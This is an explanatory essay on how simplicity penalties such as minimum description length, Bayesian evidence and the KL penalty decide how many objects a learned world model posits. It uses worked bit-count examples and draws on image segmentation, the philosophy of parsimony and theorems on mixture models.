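# How simplicity penalties decide which objects a learned world model contains

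## What does it mean for a learned model to posit an object?

A world model is a learned model that represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state changes. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the machine-learning version of the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which paired a controller with a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Engineers now train such models on video, games and robot data, often for planning. An agent runs the model forward under several candidate actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Formally, a world model assigns probabilities to the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and an action.

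That definition doesn't refer to objects, and the state could be any list of numbers. But environments contain balls, doors and people, and a model with separate variables for them differs from a model without, even if both predict the next frame equally well. How many such variables a model has, and what each one represents, depends a good deal on its simplicity penalty, meaning any part of the learning method that favors simpler models or representations.

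### A ball rolls behind a box

Suppose a fixed camera films a red ball rolling across a table. The ball passes behind a box, stays out of sight for a second and comes out on the other side.

A model whose state is just the current frame stores 12,288 numbers for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. While the box covers the ball, those numbers are the same as they would be with nothing behind the box, so the model cannot predict that the ball will reappear. Storing a few seconds of old frames would help, but the ball would then exist in the model only as a red patch in some of them.

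Other models compress everything into a single state vector. Ha and Schmidhuber's network turned each 64-by-64 frame into 32 numbers and used a recurrent network to carry memory forward. Such a vector can keep track of the ball through the gap. But the design doesn't require the ball's position to be stored separately from the box's colour or the lighting, so there may be no part of the vector that represents just the ball.

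A model with one variable per thing has one vector for the ball and another for the box, and both record position, velocity, size and colour in the same format. When the ball goes out of sight, the model keeps its vector and continues to update the position. Researchers call such vectors slots when any of them could hold any object.

Experiments have given mixed results on how much current systems retain of a hidden object. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) examined V-JEPA 2, a large video model from Meta that predicts in an internal code rather than in pixels. The experimenters rendered pairs of videos whose futures differ only inside the hidden region, then checked whether the model's prediction still contained the object. In one version of the model, the probability of "present" was 0.92 in the first 0.27-second time step after the object vanished and 0.00 in the next. Yet the same network's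 encoder, which turns video into the internal code, still gave the object's presence at 1.00. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) sent three balls behind a screen and found that one model, PWM-WROP, brought all three back in their original lanes and colours. In a related test, where a moving screen covers three objects, the video generator Seedance 2.5 appeared to delete the objects and redraw them when the screen moved away.

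### Three working tests

A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers rather than observes. The positions of the hidden ball and the visible ball are both latent variables, since the model receives only pixels. A posited object is a separate variable, slot, mixture component or symbol that a model uses to stand for one thing. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) lists what object representations in a neural network have to do, and three tests follow from that list.

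The first requirement is tracking, which means that one variable should follow one thing over time, even while it is out of sight. Appearance alone is not enough for this. In the game of cups and balls, three identical cups change places, and a player has to keep track of which is which with no visible difference between them. Some designs make tracking difficult because they tie each slot to a region of the image, so a rolling ball passes from one slot to another.

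The next test, isolation, is whether changing an object's variable changes only that object in the model's output. Greff and colleagues illustrate how a model can fail it. If a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear, and all four are active, the code fits a red apple with a green pear as well as a green apple with a red pear. It is impossible to recolour only the apple, because the code doesn't specify which colour belongs to which fruit.

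Finally, the ball's vector should be recombinable, so that it still works when the ball is next to a vase instead of a box. Greff and colleagues treat this reusability as the defining quality of an object and connect it to prediction. We can guess the covered half of a balloon from the visible half, but we can't guess from the forest behind it that there is a balloon. The object's boundary is where predictability drops, and a unit made of the balloon plus a patch of forest would be useless in any other scene.

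Models can pass these tests to a degree, but their success is easy to overstate. Researchers often train a small readout network to find an object's position, such as a ball's, in a model's internal state. If the readout succeeds, the state contains that information, but the model's own predictions may not use it. In V-JEPA 2, for example, the encoder represented the object but the prediction lost it.

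### Two ways to measure simplicity

The film of the ball also fits a different story, in which the ball stops behind the box and a second red ball, already there, rolls out at the right moment and speed. Both stories match every pixel, so we cannot choose between them by how well they fit the data.

The rule of minimum description length (MDL) chooses by counting bits. The description length of data D under a model H is the number of bits needed to state the model, plus the number needed to state the data with its help:

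L(H) + L(D | H)

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001, which a one-line program can print. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The ball is a regularity like the repeating string. A model can state its size, colour, starting point and speed once and then list only small corrections, whereas a frame-by-frame description would have to list every red pixel again in each frame.

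Bits and probabilities are interchangeable here, because under the best code an event of probability P takes −log₂ P bits. A coin toss takes one bit, and a one-in-eight event takes three. The model assigns the data a probability, which determines the length of the data part. The length of the model part is less settled. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so a careless choice of code makes the whole procedure arbitrary. What it means for a model to posit an object therefore depends partly on the description language, which is the set of shapes, properties and rules the model may use to describe data, together with the number of bits each takes.

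Bayesian statistics arrives at a penalty without putting one in. The evidence for a model, also called the marginal likelihood, is the probability it gives the data after averaging over its parameters w:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) P(w | H) dw

*Bayesian Model Selection on Random Networks* (2020) describes the evidence as the probability that parameter values drawn at random would generate exactly the observed data. A flexible model could generate many data sets, so it gives each little probability. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, writes the evidence as the best fit the model can achieve multiplied by an "Occam factor" smaller than one. For a single parameter, this factor is roughly the range of values still plausible after seeing the data, divided by the range allowed beforehand. If a width could have been anything up to 100 pixels and the data narrow it to a 5-pixel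 range, the factor is 1/20. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) points out that this ratio enters K times for K such parameters, and an extra object adds several parameters.

MacKay works through a scene similar to the ball and the box. A picture shows a tree trunk with a box shape sticking out on either side, equal in height and colour, and the question is whether there is one box behind the tree or two. MacKay allows 20 possible values each for a box's location, width and height, and 16 colours. Only one setting of the single box fits the picture, so its evidence is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/16, or one in 128,000. Two boxes would have to match in height and colour by chance, and each would need an edge hidden behind the tree, which lowers the evidence to about one in 164 million. This is about 17 bits for one box and 27 for two. MacKay gives both hypotheses the same prior probability,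 so the posterior odds favour the single box by roughly 1,000 to 1. The margin depends on these assumptions, and with only two possible box colours it would shrink to 160 to 1.

The two methods usually agree, and it takes only a line to see why. Set L(H) = −log₂ P(H) and L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H), and then

L(H) + L(D | H) = −log₂ [P(H) P(D | H)] = −log₂ P(H | D) + constant

so the shortest message belongs to the most probable model. If the message also has to spell out parameter values, the sender must decide how precisely to state them. At the best precision, MacKay notes, the parameter part is almost exactly as long as the Occam factor would predict. The history bears this out. In 1978 Rissanen, starting from codes, and Schwarz, starting from Bayesian evidence, reached the same formula for large samples: the misfit of the best parameters plus (k/2) log n, for k parameters and n data points.

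MacKay concludes that MDL has no apparent advantage over working with probabilities directly. Grünwald rejects the view that MDL is merely a special case of Bayesian inference. MDL permits codes that do not come from any prior, and a code's length does not depend on whether any of the models is true. Statisticians call a model family misspecified when no model in it matches the process that produced the data. Models of video are normally misspecified, and in that case, as with small samples, MDL and Bayesian inference can give different results.

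### Where the price falls

The effect of a simplicity penalty depends on what it counts as well as how strong it is. If a model learns from a film of ten billiard balls and the penalty grows with the number of entities, each ball is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, mentions a model built to allow this, where the number of slots in use is a latent variable. If the penalty instead grows with the number of kinds, ten balls that share one description of shape and weight add little more to it than one ball does. A strong penalty on kinds therefore makes the model treat similar things as alike without reducing how many there are.

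A simplicity penalty can also apply to interactions between objects. Ten balls form 45 pairs, and Zidan and colleagues list the quadratic growth in the number of pairs as a drawback of object-based models. The penalty can apply to laws too. Grünwald imagines a table that lists the heights from which an object was dropped and the time each fall took. Stating one quadratic formula takes some bits once but saves bits on every row.

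Positing fewer objects can require more complicated laws. A model that stops representing a ball when it goes behind a box has one less object, but it then needs a special law by which balls vanish at one edge of a box and appear at the other. If the model keeps the hidden ball, it can use the ordinary law of motion.

The remaining place is the information stored about each entity, and in neural networks this usually means the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler). It belongs to the variational autoencoder, a network with an encoder that turns an image into a probability distribution over latent variables and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. Training maximises

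expected log P(image | latents) − β × KL(latents given the image ‖ default distribution)

The KL term measures how far the distribution for this image departs from a fixed default. It is zero if the latent variables carry no information about the image, and it grows as they carry more. With β = 1 the whole expression is a lower bound on the log evidence, so the KL term is the same penalty as before, applied to one image at a time. A larger β penalizes the same amount of information more heavily.

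Dittadi found that some networks trained with β = 4 on scenes with a cube stopped representing the cube's rotation. They reconstructed it in the right place and colour, but as a cylinder, which is the average of the cube over all its orientations. Dittadi's explanation is that a network leaves out any information that would increase the encoding penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error, and that representing a small object reduces the error only slightly because the object covers few pixels. By the same reasoning, a small enough ball could disappear altogether.

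Many neural networks don't penalize the number of objects, but cap it with a fixed number of slots. A penalty would weigh each additional object against the improvement in fit, while a cap only limits the total. If a network has seven slots and no penalty, nothing discourages it from spreading three things on a table over all seven. If there are nine things, some slot has to hold more than one.

### Splitting, merging and the need for a standard

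Splitting means representing one thing by several posited objects, for example by using one slot for a ball's stripe and another for the rest of the ball. Merging means representing several things by one posited object. A merge step is a merge that the learner makes to simplify its model.

The number of objects in a scene depends on granularity, the level (part, whole or group) at which one divides the scene. Greff and colleagues give the example of a stack of chairs, which is one object to someone carrying it to another room and several to someone counting chairs. A person repairing a chair needs to treat its legs and seat as separate objects. Divisions do not always nest, because a page of text can be divided into lines or into sentences, and a sentence may start partway through one line and end partway through another. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have not agreed on a general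 definition of an object, so any claim that a model found the correct objects needs a standard of correctness.

One standard for judging a model's objects is the process that generated the data. If a graphics program placed five shapes in a scene, the right number of objects is five. Theorists need this standard for identifiability, a guarantee that every model meeting stated conditions recovers the same latent variables, up to relabelling. The standard works well for synthetic scenes, but it is unclear what the true variables behind an ordinary photograph would be. Rissanen, the main originator of MDL, refused to assume that any distribution in the model family had generated the data, and on that view there may be no true variables to recover.

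Human judgement is another standard for what counts as an object. Tests of object discovery compare a model's regions with reference masks, but *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can score well without discovering objects itself. On Movi-E, a set of synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 scanned objects each, the best slot network in the comparison scored 29.9 on a measure of how well masks fit objects. A segmentation model scored 63.8 on the same measure after training on ready-made masks of other images, which reflected how people divide scenes into objects.

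The third standard is usefulness for prediction and control. Zidan and colleagues argue that a world model does not need to reproduce the world in detail as long as it keeps what prediction and control require. A model may meet this standard very well without containing recognisable objects. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans with an internal state trained only to predict rewards, position values and moves, and it reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. Rubinstein and colleagues found a consistent lack of evidence that object-based models learn from fewer examples, a benefit often claimed for them.

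The standards can give different object counts even for a simple scene. Suppose a simulator builds a toy from two blocks, paints them the same colour and glues them together. The generating program contains two blocks, but most people would see one toy. Predicting the scene requires only one object as long as the glue holds.

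## When is an extra object worth the bits it costs?

Under MDL, a learner should add another object to its model when the object shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to describe the object. For a simple enough image, we can calculate both amounts by hand and see which objects end up in the model.

### The break-even size of a patch

As an example, a camera records a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels. The background has grey level 100, and the camera adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every pixel. The description language has one kind of object, a rectangle with a uniform grey level. Its top left corner can be any of the 4,096 pixels, so its position takes 12 bits. Width and height have 16 possible values each, so the size takes 8 bits, and choosing one of 256 grey levels takes another 8. Describing a rectangle therefore takes 28 bits.

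In return, the pixels inside it become cheaper to describe. If the model predicts grey level m and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best code spends this many bits on a pixel of value x:

(x − m)² / (2σ² ln 2) + constant

The constant is the same with or without the rectangle, so only the squared error matters. Suppose the pixel belongs to a patch that is brighter than the background by a contrast c. A model without the rectangle predicts a value that is too low by c, and its expected squared error is c² + σ². A model with the rectangle has only the noise left, which is σ². The expected saving per pixel is the difference between the two:

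c² / (2σ² ln 2)

At a contrast of 20, each pixel saves 400 / (200 × 0.693), or 2.89 bits. A 3 by 3 pixel patch saves 26 bits, but describing a rectangle takes 28, so the shortest description leaves the patch out and treats its brightness as noise. A 4 by 4 patch saves 46 bits, so the learner includes it as an object.

Whether a patch is worth including depends on its contrast as well as its size. It needs 39 pixels at contrast 10, ten at contrast 20, and three at contrast 40. These are averages, and the noise in a particular image can change the result. The saving from the 3 by 3 patch has a standard deviation of about 9 bits, so it would exceed the 28 bits needed to describe the patch in roughly four images out of ten. The saving from the 4 by 4 patch would be too small in about 6 percent of images.

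A lower penalty would let the learner find the small patch too, but it would also make the learner more likely to mistake noise for an object. Picking out one rectangle from 2²⁸, or about 268 million, takes 28 bits. With that many candidates, some will fit a chance cluster of bright pixels quite well even if the image contains nothing but noise. The penalty guards against these false finds, but it also makes the learner miss small, faint things that are really there.

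### Early programs that counted bits

Computer vision researchers were already dividing images this way in the 1980s. *Constructing Simple Stable Descriptions for Image Partitioning* (Leclerc, 1989) looks for the regions that give the shortest complete description of an image, including its noise. The penalty for misfit is the same as in the formula above, but the penalty for regions differs because a region may have any outline. The description traces each boundary one pixel edge at a time, and each step takes between 1.6 and 2 bits because the line can go straight, left or right. The total therefore grows with the number of regions and the length of their boundaries.

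This freedom of shape takes more bits. Describing the 4 by 4 patch this way takes 12 bits for a starting point, 8 for the grey level and 25 to 32 for the 16 boundary steps, a total of 45 to 52. Positing the patch saves 46 bits, so it is now a borderline case, although it was clearly worth positing as a rectangle.

Leclerc tested the program on a synthetic image with two flat regions and increasing amounts of noise. With little noise, the program recovered every detail of the boundary. When the noise was twice as large as the contrast, it lost some of the detail but still found two regions, and in an image of pure noise it found no boundaries. Boundaries can also vanish when the contrast is too low for the size of the region, as happened with the 3 by 3 patch. In another test, tripling the penalty for a boundary changed only the weakly supported boundaries. Varying the penalty is a useful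 check on any posited object, because an object that survives a large change doesn't depend on the exact number of bits someone chose.

The shortest description is hard to find because the number of ways to divide an image grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so no program can try them all. Leclerc's program began with a close copy of the noisy image and smoothed it step by step, without smoothing across the boundaries it had already found. For images one pixel high, where a computer can find the shortest description, the program's descriptions were almost always within 2 to 3 percent of the shortest length.

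Zhu and Yuille (1996), in *Region competition*, derived another algorithm from a generalized Bayesian and MDL criterion, in which neighbouring regions compete for the pixels along their shared boundary. The algorithm always reaches a local minimum, a division that no small change would improve, but a very different division might still have a shorter description. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Foreground Extraction via Deep Region Competition*, applied the idea to neural networks that separate objects from their background without labelled examples.

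Juengling (2014), in *Advances in Piecewise Smooth Image Reconstruction*, found that Leclerc's method was too slow for many uses and that its success depended heavily on how the user set the penalties. Juengling's version has one penalty parameter instead of two and runs at least ten times faster. On the Berkeley benchmark for detecting boundaries in photographs, it did better than the Canny edge detector, a standard method that detects sharp local changes in brightness.

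### A second frame

The 3 by 3 patch missed the threshold by 2 bits in a single image. Suppose the image is the first frame of a film and the patch moves at a constant velocity. If the language allows eight horizontal and eight vertical speeds, a velocity takes 6 bits and a moving rectangle takes 34. Over two frames the patch saves 52 bits, which is more than 34, so the learner adds it to its model.

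This only works if the learner treats the patch in the second frame as the same object as the patch in the first. Two unrelated rectangles, one per frame, would take 56 bits to describe and save 52, so the shortest description would leave out both. If the learner tracks a single object, it states the size and grey level once and works out the second position from the velocity. Even a patch that jumped to a random place would be worth tracking, because stating its new position takes 12 bits, which brings the total to 40, still less than the 52 saved.

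With enough frames, even very small objects are worth adding to the model. A single pixel at contrast 20 saves only 2.89 bits per frame, but if it moves steadily, after twelve frames it has saved more than the 34 bits needed to describe it.

*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) states the break-even rule in a general form. In its model, a learner describes its experience with a fixed set of dimensions and may add a new one for a fixed penalty. It adds the dimension only if this removes more total error than the penalty. In one of the paper's examples, a single observation leaves a squared error of 4, which is too little to justify the addition, but three copies of it leave an error of 12, which is enough. The copies contain no new information, but the penalty applies only once, while the new dimension reduces the error on all three.

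### Patches that turn together

Motion can also reduce the number of objects. Suppose two 4 by 4 patches cross the image side by side and always change direction together. If the model treats them as separate objects, each turn requires two new velocities, or 12 bits. If it merges them into one object with two parts, each turn requires one velocity, or 6 bits. After ten turns, the merged description is shorter by 60 bits, minus the few needed to record that the patches belong together.

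Both descriptions predict exactly the same pixels. The 60-bit difference between them, like the difference between one box and two in MacKay's example, measures how unlikely a coincidence is. Two independent patches would have the same velocity one time in 64, so the chance of their velocities matching ten times in a row is one in 2⁶⁰.

On the eleventh turn, one patch goes left and the other goes right. If the model keeps them merged, it puts one patch in the wrong place, predicting a patch at 16 pixels that show only background and background at 16 pixels that show the patch. At 2.89 bits each, encoding these 32 errors takes 92 bits in every frame, whereas a second velocity adds 6 bits once. Even if the patch is only one pixel from its predicted position, encoding the eight wrong pixels takes 23 bits. The learner should therefore split the object as soon as its parts separate.

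The shortest description of the whole film still has one object for the first ten turns, because a joint description takes fewer bits there. The toy made of two glued blocks is similar. Infants also use common motion to decide what belongs together.

### One shaded square or three flat ones

So far every patch has had a single grey level, the only kind of object the language can describe exactly. Real surfaces are rarely so even. Suppose the image contains a 16-by-16-pixel square whose grey level rises smoothly from 140 on the left to 180 on the right. Most people would call this one shaded square.

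A flat rectangle can only match the square's average, 160. Grey levels spread evenly over a range R have a variance of R²/12, which is 133 for a range of 40. This adds 0.96 bits per pixel to the bits needed to encode the noise, or 246 bits over the 256 pixels. If the model cuts the square into k vertical strips of equal width, each strip covers a range of only 40/k, and the extra falls to 246/k² bits, which is 62 for two strips, 27 for three and 15 for four.

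The first cut therefore saves about 185 bits, the second 34 and the third 12. Each cut also adds a rectangle, which takes 28 bits to describe, so only the first two shorten the description. The shortest description has about three flat rectangles where we see one square. This splitting happens even though the penalty is working as intended, because the language can't express shading and the learner has to approximate it with additional objects.

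If the language also allows slope, a sloped rectangle needs 8 extra bits for the change in grey level across it and 8 for the change from top to bottom. One sloped rectangle takes 44 bits and leaves no error apart from the noise. Three flat rectangles take 84 bits and leave another 27 bits of error, 111 in all. The sloped description is 67 bits shorter, so the richer language represents the square as one object instead of three. A square of this size needs a range of just over 10 grey levels before slope saves more than the 16 bits it adds, so fainter shading is left in the noise.

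Leclerc found the same effect in experiments. One test image contained a ramp that differed clearly from the background at both ends but matched it exactly in the middle. When the language included slopes, the program outlined the entire ramp as one region. The Canny edge detector left a gap in the middle because there was no local change in brightness to detect. On a photograph of a face, the program with slopes alone drew weakly supported boundaries across the cheeks and chin, where the shading curves. These false boundaries disappeared once the language also allowed curved shading. Leclerc concluded, like Grünwald, that simplicity always depends on the language.

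Mobahi, Rao and colleagues later extended the language to textured surfaces in *Segmentation of Natural Images by Texture and Boundary Compression* (2010). They described each region by the statistics of its texture, so an uneven region did not have to be divided. Their program merges small regions into larger ones, looking for the division that encodes all the textures and boundaries in the fewest bits.

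With more data, a learner without slope posits more pieces instead of settling on one square. Suppose a sharper camera photographs the same square with the same noise per pixel. Each time the resolution doubles, the number of pixels quadruples, and so does the number of bits needed to encode any misfit. Describing a rectangle takes only 4 more bits, because its position and size now have more possible values.

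| Width of the square (pixels) | Price of a rectangle (bits) | Saved by the last worthwhile cut (bits) | Saved by one more cut (bits) | Flat rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28 | 34 | 12 | 3 |
| 32 | 32 | 48 | 22 | 4 |
| 64 | 36 | 48 | 29 | 6 |
| 128 | 40 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

If each strip took a fixed number of bits, the number of strips would grow without limit, as the cube root of the number of pixels, because no finite number of flat strips equals a smooth ramp. The model is misspecified, and more data makes smaller misfits worth correcting. Theorems about statistical mixtures describe similar growth in the number of components when the assumed component shape is wrong. If the language includes slope, the square stays one object at every resolution.

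More data therefore adds the 3 by 3 patch, which was really in the scene, but it also adds more strips, which are not separate things in the scene. Description length alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, because in both an extra rectangle saves more bits than it takes to describe.

### Kinds and individuals

The number of bits needed to describe an object also depends on what else is in the scene. Suppose an image contains ten identical 4 by 4 patches. Describing each one separately takes 280 bits. But the model can encode the size and grey level once, as a kind of object, in 16 bits, and then encode each individual patch of that kind as a 12-bit position. The total is about 136 bits, less than half as much.

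Once the model has described a kind of object, each further individual of that kind takes few extra bits. A single 3 by 3 patch saves 26 bits but takes 28 to describe, so the learner leaves it out. Two identical patches save 52 bits and take 40, so it includes both. Each copy still needs bits for its position, though. A 2 by 2 patch at contrast 20 saves 11.5 bits, slightly less than its position takes to encode, so in a still image no number of identical copies would make it worth including.

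Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a good theory should keep down the number of kinds, the number of individuals or both. The kinds-only view is associated with David Lewis, who wrote in 1973 that he recognised "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony", meaning a preference for fewer individuals. The question mattered to Lewis because he believed that countless other possible worlds are as real as ours. If only kinds count, adding more worlds of the same kind as ours doesn't make his theory less parsimonious. Sendłak (2018), in *On Quantitative and Qualitative Parsimony*, disputes that defence.

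Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, argues that the number of individuals matters too. His main example is the neutrino, which Wolfgang Pauli and Enrico Fermi proposed in the 1930s to explain why energy and spin seemed to go missing when certain atoms decayed. They supposed that each decay releases one neutrino. A theory with seventeen million neutrinos per decay, each carrying a tiny share of the missing energy and spin, would have fitted the observations equally well. Lewis's rule gives no reason to reject that theory, because it also adds only one new kind of particle, yet hardly anyone would take it seriously. The extra neutrinos can't be dismissed as idle, because the theory needs all of them to account for the missing energy and spin.

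Nolan adds that we should count individuals within each kind. Many people who accept modern mathematics believe in infinitely many sets. If only the total number of objects mattered, they would have no reason to posit one neutrino rather than seventeen million.

A reply on Lewis's side is that scientists often don't care how many objects a theory posits. Jansson and Tallant, in *Quantitative Parsimony*, quote the philosopher of physics David Wallace, who points out that cosmologists don't consider a theory less likely because it posits more galaxies. They add that a universe that ends sooner will contain fewer neutrinos, but nobody thinks this is a reason to expect an early end.

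One way to reconcile these intuitions is to ask how the extra individuals affect the rest of the theory. Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, accepts that positing one neutrino per decay is better than positing ten, but denies that the number itself is the reason. If each decay released ten neutrinos with a spin of 1/20, we would expect to see one on its own sometimes, but no experiment had found a missing spin of 1/20. A defender of the theory could add a law that neutrinos always come in tens, but that would complicate the theory. In support of this view, Baker argues that if physicists had already accepted particles of both spins, the preference for one particle over ten would be much weaker and might disappear.

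Baker's argument works best when the effects of identical things add up. Jansson and Tallant want an account that also covers the discovery of Neptune, where astronomers posited one unseen planet to explain the motion of Uranus, although two could have explained it. They propose comparing the number of individuals only between rival explanations of the same observation. In their examples, the theory with more individuals needs an additional assumption to fit the evidence equally well. A theory plus an assumption can't be more probable than the theory alone, so the theory with more individuals is less probable than its rival once the assumption is added.

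Counting bits supports parts of both positions. If extra individuals carried no penalty, as under Lewis's rule, the learner could place a patch on every chance cluster of bright pixels. The penalty must therefore count the bits used to locate objects one by one. Unobserved galaxies need no coordinates, and a law that fills space with them is about the same length however many there are. The seventeen million neutrinos are an intermediate case. The law has to include their number, which takes about 24 bits, but only once, not for every decay.

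A rule about kinds has another problem, which is that the number of kinds depends on how we divide up the world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* points out. For the ten patches, the learner can choose a division by counting bits. Suppose one patch is 4 grey levels brighter than the others. Ignoring the difference adds about 2 bits over the patch's 16 pixels, while giving the patch its own grey level adds 8, so the learner treats all ten as alike. If the difference is more than about 8 grey levels, the separate grey level is worth stating. The language still determines which properties can distinguish kinds, and here those are only size and grey level.

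## Does a Bayesian model find the right number of things as data accumulate?

The shaded square broke into strips because no flat rectangle could match it. Statisticians have proved general theorems about this problem for mixture models, which are the simplest learned models that posit entities. A mixture model treats the data as coming from several sources. Each source has a component, a probability distribution with its own centre and spread, and the probability density of an observation x is

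f(x) = w₁ f(x | θ₁) + … + w_K f(x | θ_K)

Here θ_k denotes the parameters of component k, and the weight w_k is the share of the data that comes from it. If the observations are pixels, a component can stand for one thing in the scene. If they are whole animals, it stands for a kind, such as a species. AXIOM, an agent that learns to play simple video games, consists largely of such mixtures.

### Seal skulls in 1968

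Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, chose the number of classes that gave the shortest message. Their message has five parts: the number of classes, a dictionary of class names, a description of each class, the class of each object, and each object's measurements in the code for its class. Common classes get short names, and an object near the average of its class takes few bits to describe.

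Each class takes bits to describe, which keeps the number of classes down. Larger classes justify more precise descriptions. The best rounding step for the mean of a class with n members is √(12/n) standard deviations, which is half a standard deviation for 48 members and a tenth for 1,200.

Wallace and Boulton's program sorted 217 seal skulls from six species, using about 30 measurements of each skull and no information about species or sex. It found seven classes, but most of them were the males or the females of a species, so the classes didn't match the species even though the number was close. The program also merged two species, *A. pusillus* and *A. doriferus*, whose skulls people can hardly tell apart either. Their average measurements seldom differed by more than 0.3 standard deviations. Wallace and Boulton expected larger samples to separate such classes, since more data make smaller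 differences worth describing.

### Two priors on the number of components

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the number of components, K, and updates it on the data. The direct way to do this is with a finite mixture model. The learner assumes that the data were generated by first drawing K, perhaps from a distribution in which each further component is 0.9 times as probable as the one before, then drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one), and finally drawing each component's parameters. The factor of 0.9 adds a penalty of only 0.15 bits per component, so nearly all of the simplicity penalty comes from the evidence.

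The Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components, but only some of them produce observed data. One way to generate the components' weights is stick-breaking, in which a random fraction of a stick of length one is broken off as the first weight, a random fraction of the remainder as the second, and so on. A concentration parameter α controls how large these fractions tend to be. If α = 1, the weights are on average a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on.

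The same prior also gives a rule for assigning data points to clusters, where a cluster is the set of points that come from one component. Point number i opens a new cluster with probability

α / (α + i − 1)

and otherwise joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size. New clusters become rarer but never stop. With α = 1, the prior expects about 5 clusters among 100 points, 10 among 10,000 and 14 among a million.

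### One bell curve, many clusters

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, applied this model to data from a single standard normal distribution. The model's components are normal with the correct spread, the prior on their centres is also standard normal, and α = 1. They proved that the posterior probability of a single cluster still goes to 0 as the data accumulate.

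Their formulas show why. With 1,000 points, the prior probability that all of them share one cluster is 1/1,000. The prior probability that one particular point is alone and the other 999 share a cluster is 1/(1,000 × 999). Any of the 1,000 points could be the lone one, so the total probability of such splits is 1/999. Before the learner sees any data, splitting off a lone point is therefore about as probable as not splitting.

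The data barely change these odds. Giving a point at position x its own cluster multiplies the probability of the data by about e^(x²/4)/√2, which is 0.71 at the centre, 1.9 at two standard deviations, and exactly 1 on average over a standard normal distribution. Splits that remove two points add half as much probability as splits that remove one, splits that remove three add a third as much, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and so do the odds against a single cluster. In a large sample, splits that remove up to ten points are enough to make two clusters 2.9 times as probable as one.

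A finite mixture with a prior on the number of components gives tiny clusters a low prior probability. With two components and a uniform prior on their weights, all 1,001 possible splits of the 1,000 points by size, from 0 and 1,000 to 1,000 and 0, are equally probable. The prior probability that one component contains exactly one point is therefore 2/1,001, a penalty of about 9 bits, and this penalty rises as the sample grows.

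Miller and Harrison's result concerns the probability of each number of clusters, summed over all the ways of dividing the points into that many clusters. Any single split that removes one of the 1,000 points is much less probable than no split, unless that point lies more than about 5.4 standard deviations from the centre. A message like Wallace and Boulton's has to specify one division, so it would normally keep all the points in one cluster. The estimate of the overall density is also sound, because the extra clusters contain so few points.

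### When the assumed shape is slightly wrong

The finite mixture does find the right number if its assumptions hold. Nobile proved in 1994 that its posterior concentrates on the true number of components, provided that the components have exactly the assumed shape and that different finite mixtures never produce the same distribution. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that the guarantee fails once the shape is even slightly wrong. For every finite k,

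P(K = k | x₁, …, x_N) → 0 as N → ∞

The theorem assumes that the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the model's components, but that such mixtures can approximate it as closely as we like. The prior must give positive probability to the mixtures within any given distance of the true distribution, however small. The components must also meet regularity conditions, as normal distributions with unknown mean and variance do. One condition is that a component becomes either infinitely flat or infinitely peaked as its parameters go to extreme values.

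The proof has two steps. First, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on distributions arbitrarily close to the true one. Second, for any k, every mixture of k or fewer components is at least some fixed distance from the true distribution. The posterior probability of k or fewer components therefore goes to zero as data accumulate.

Counting bits shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the data come from one Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. The best single normal component needs 0.10 more bits per point than the Laplace distribution itself, which adds up to 104 bits on 1,000 points and 1,044 on 10,000. Describing another component's centre, spread and weight takes about (3/2) log₂ n bits for n points, which is 15 for the smaller sample and 20 for the larger. As with the shaded square, the excess soon outgrows the penalty,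 so no fixed penalty per component can permanently stop the number of components from growing.

Cai and colleagues tested this on samples of 50 to 10,000 points. With data from normal distributions, the posterior settled on the correct number, but with Laplace data it kept moving to higher numbers as the sample grew. This also happened when only 1 percent of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest came from two normal ones. On gene-expression data from about 3,000 mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types when given 100 cells, but found more types as the sample grew. Setting an upper limit on the number doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates at the limit.

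### How large the excess is in practice

These theorems concern unlimited data and don't establish how large the error is at ordinary sample sizes. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, generated 50 data sets of 10,000 points each from four normally distributed clusters, the smallest with 1 percent of the points. The Dirichlet process mixture often gave too many clusters, but the extra ones were small and changed from one posterior sample to the next.

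That makes them fairly easy to remove. Researchers usually report one representative clustering, which they compute from how often each pair of points shares a cluster across thousands of posterior samples. Two methods for doing this returned exactly four clusters in all 50 data sets, but another popular method returned 161 clusters in one example, so the choice of method matters a lot.

The same summaries still gave too many clusters when the components had the wrong shape. One of the four clusters was a tilted ellipse, and Chaumeny and colleagues refitted the data with components that could stretch only along the horizontal and vertical axes. The model covered the tilted cluster with four components, and the best summary gave seven clusters in most data sets. The extra components are large and appear in sample after sample, so averaging doesn't remove them.

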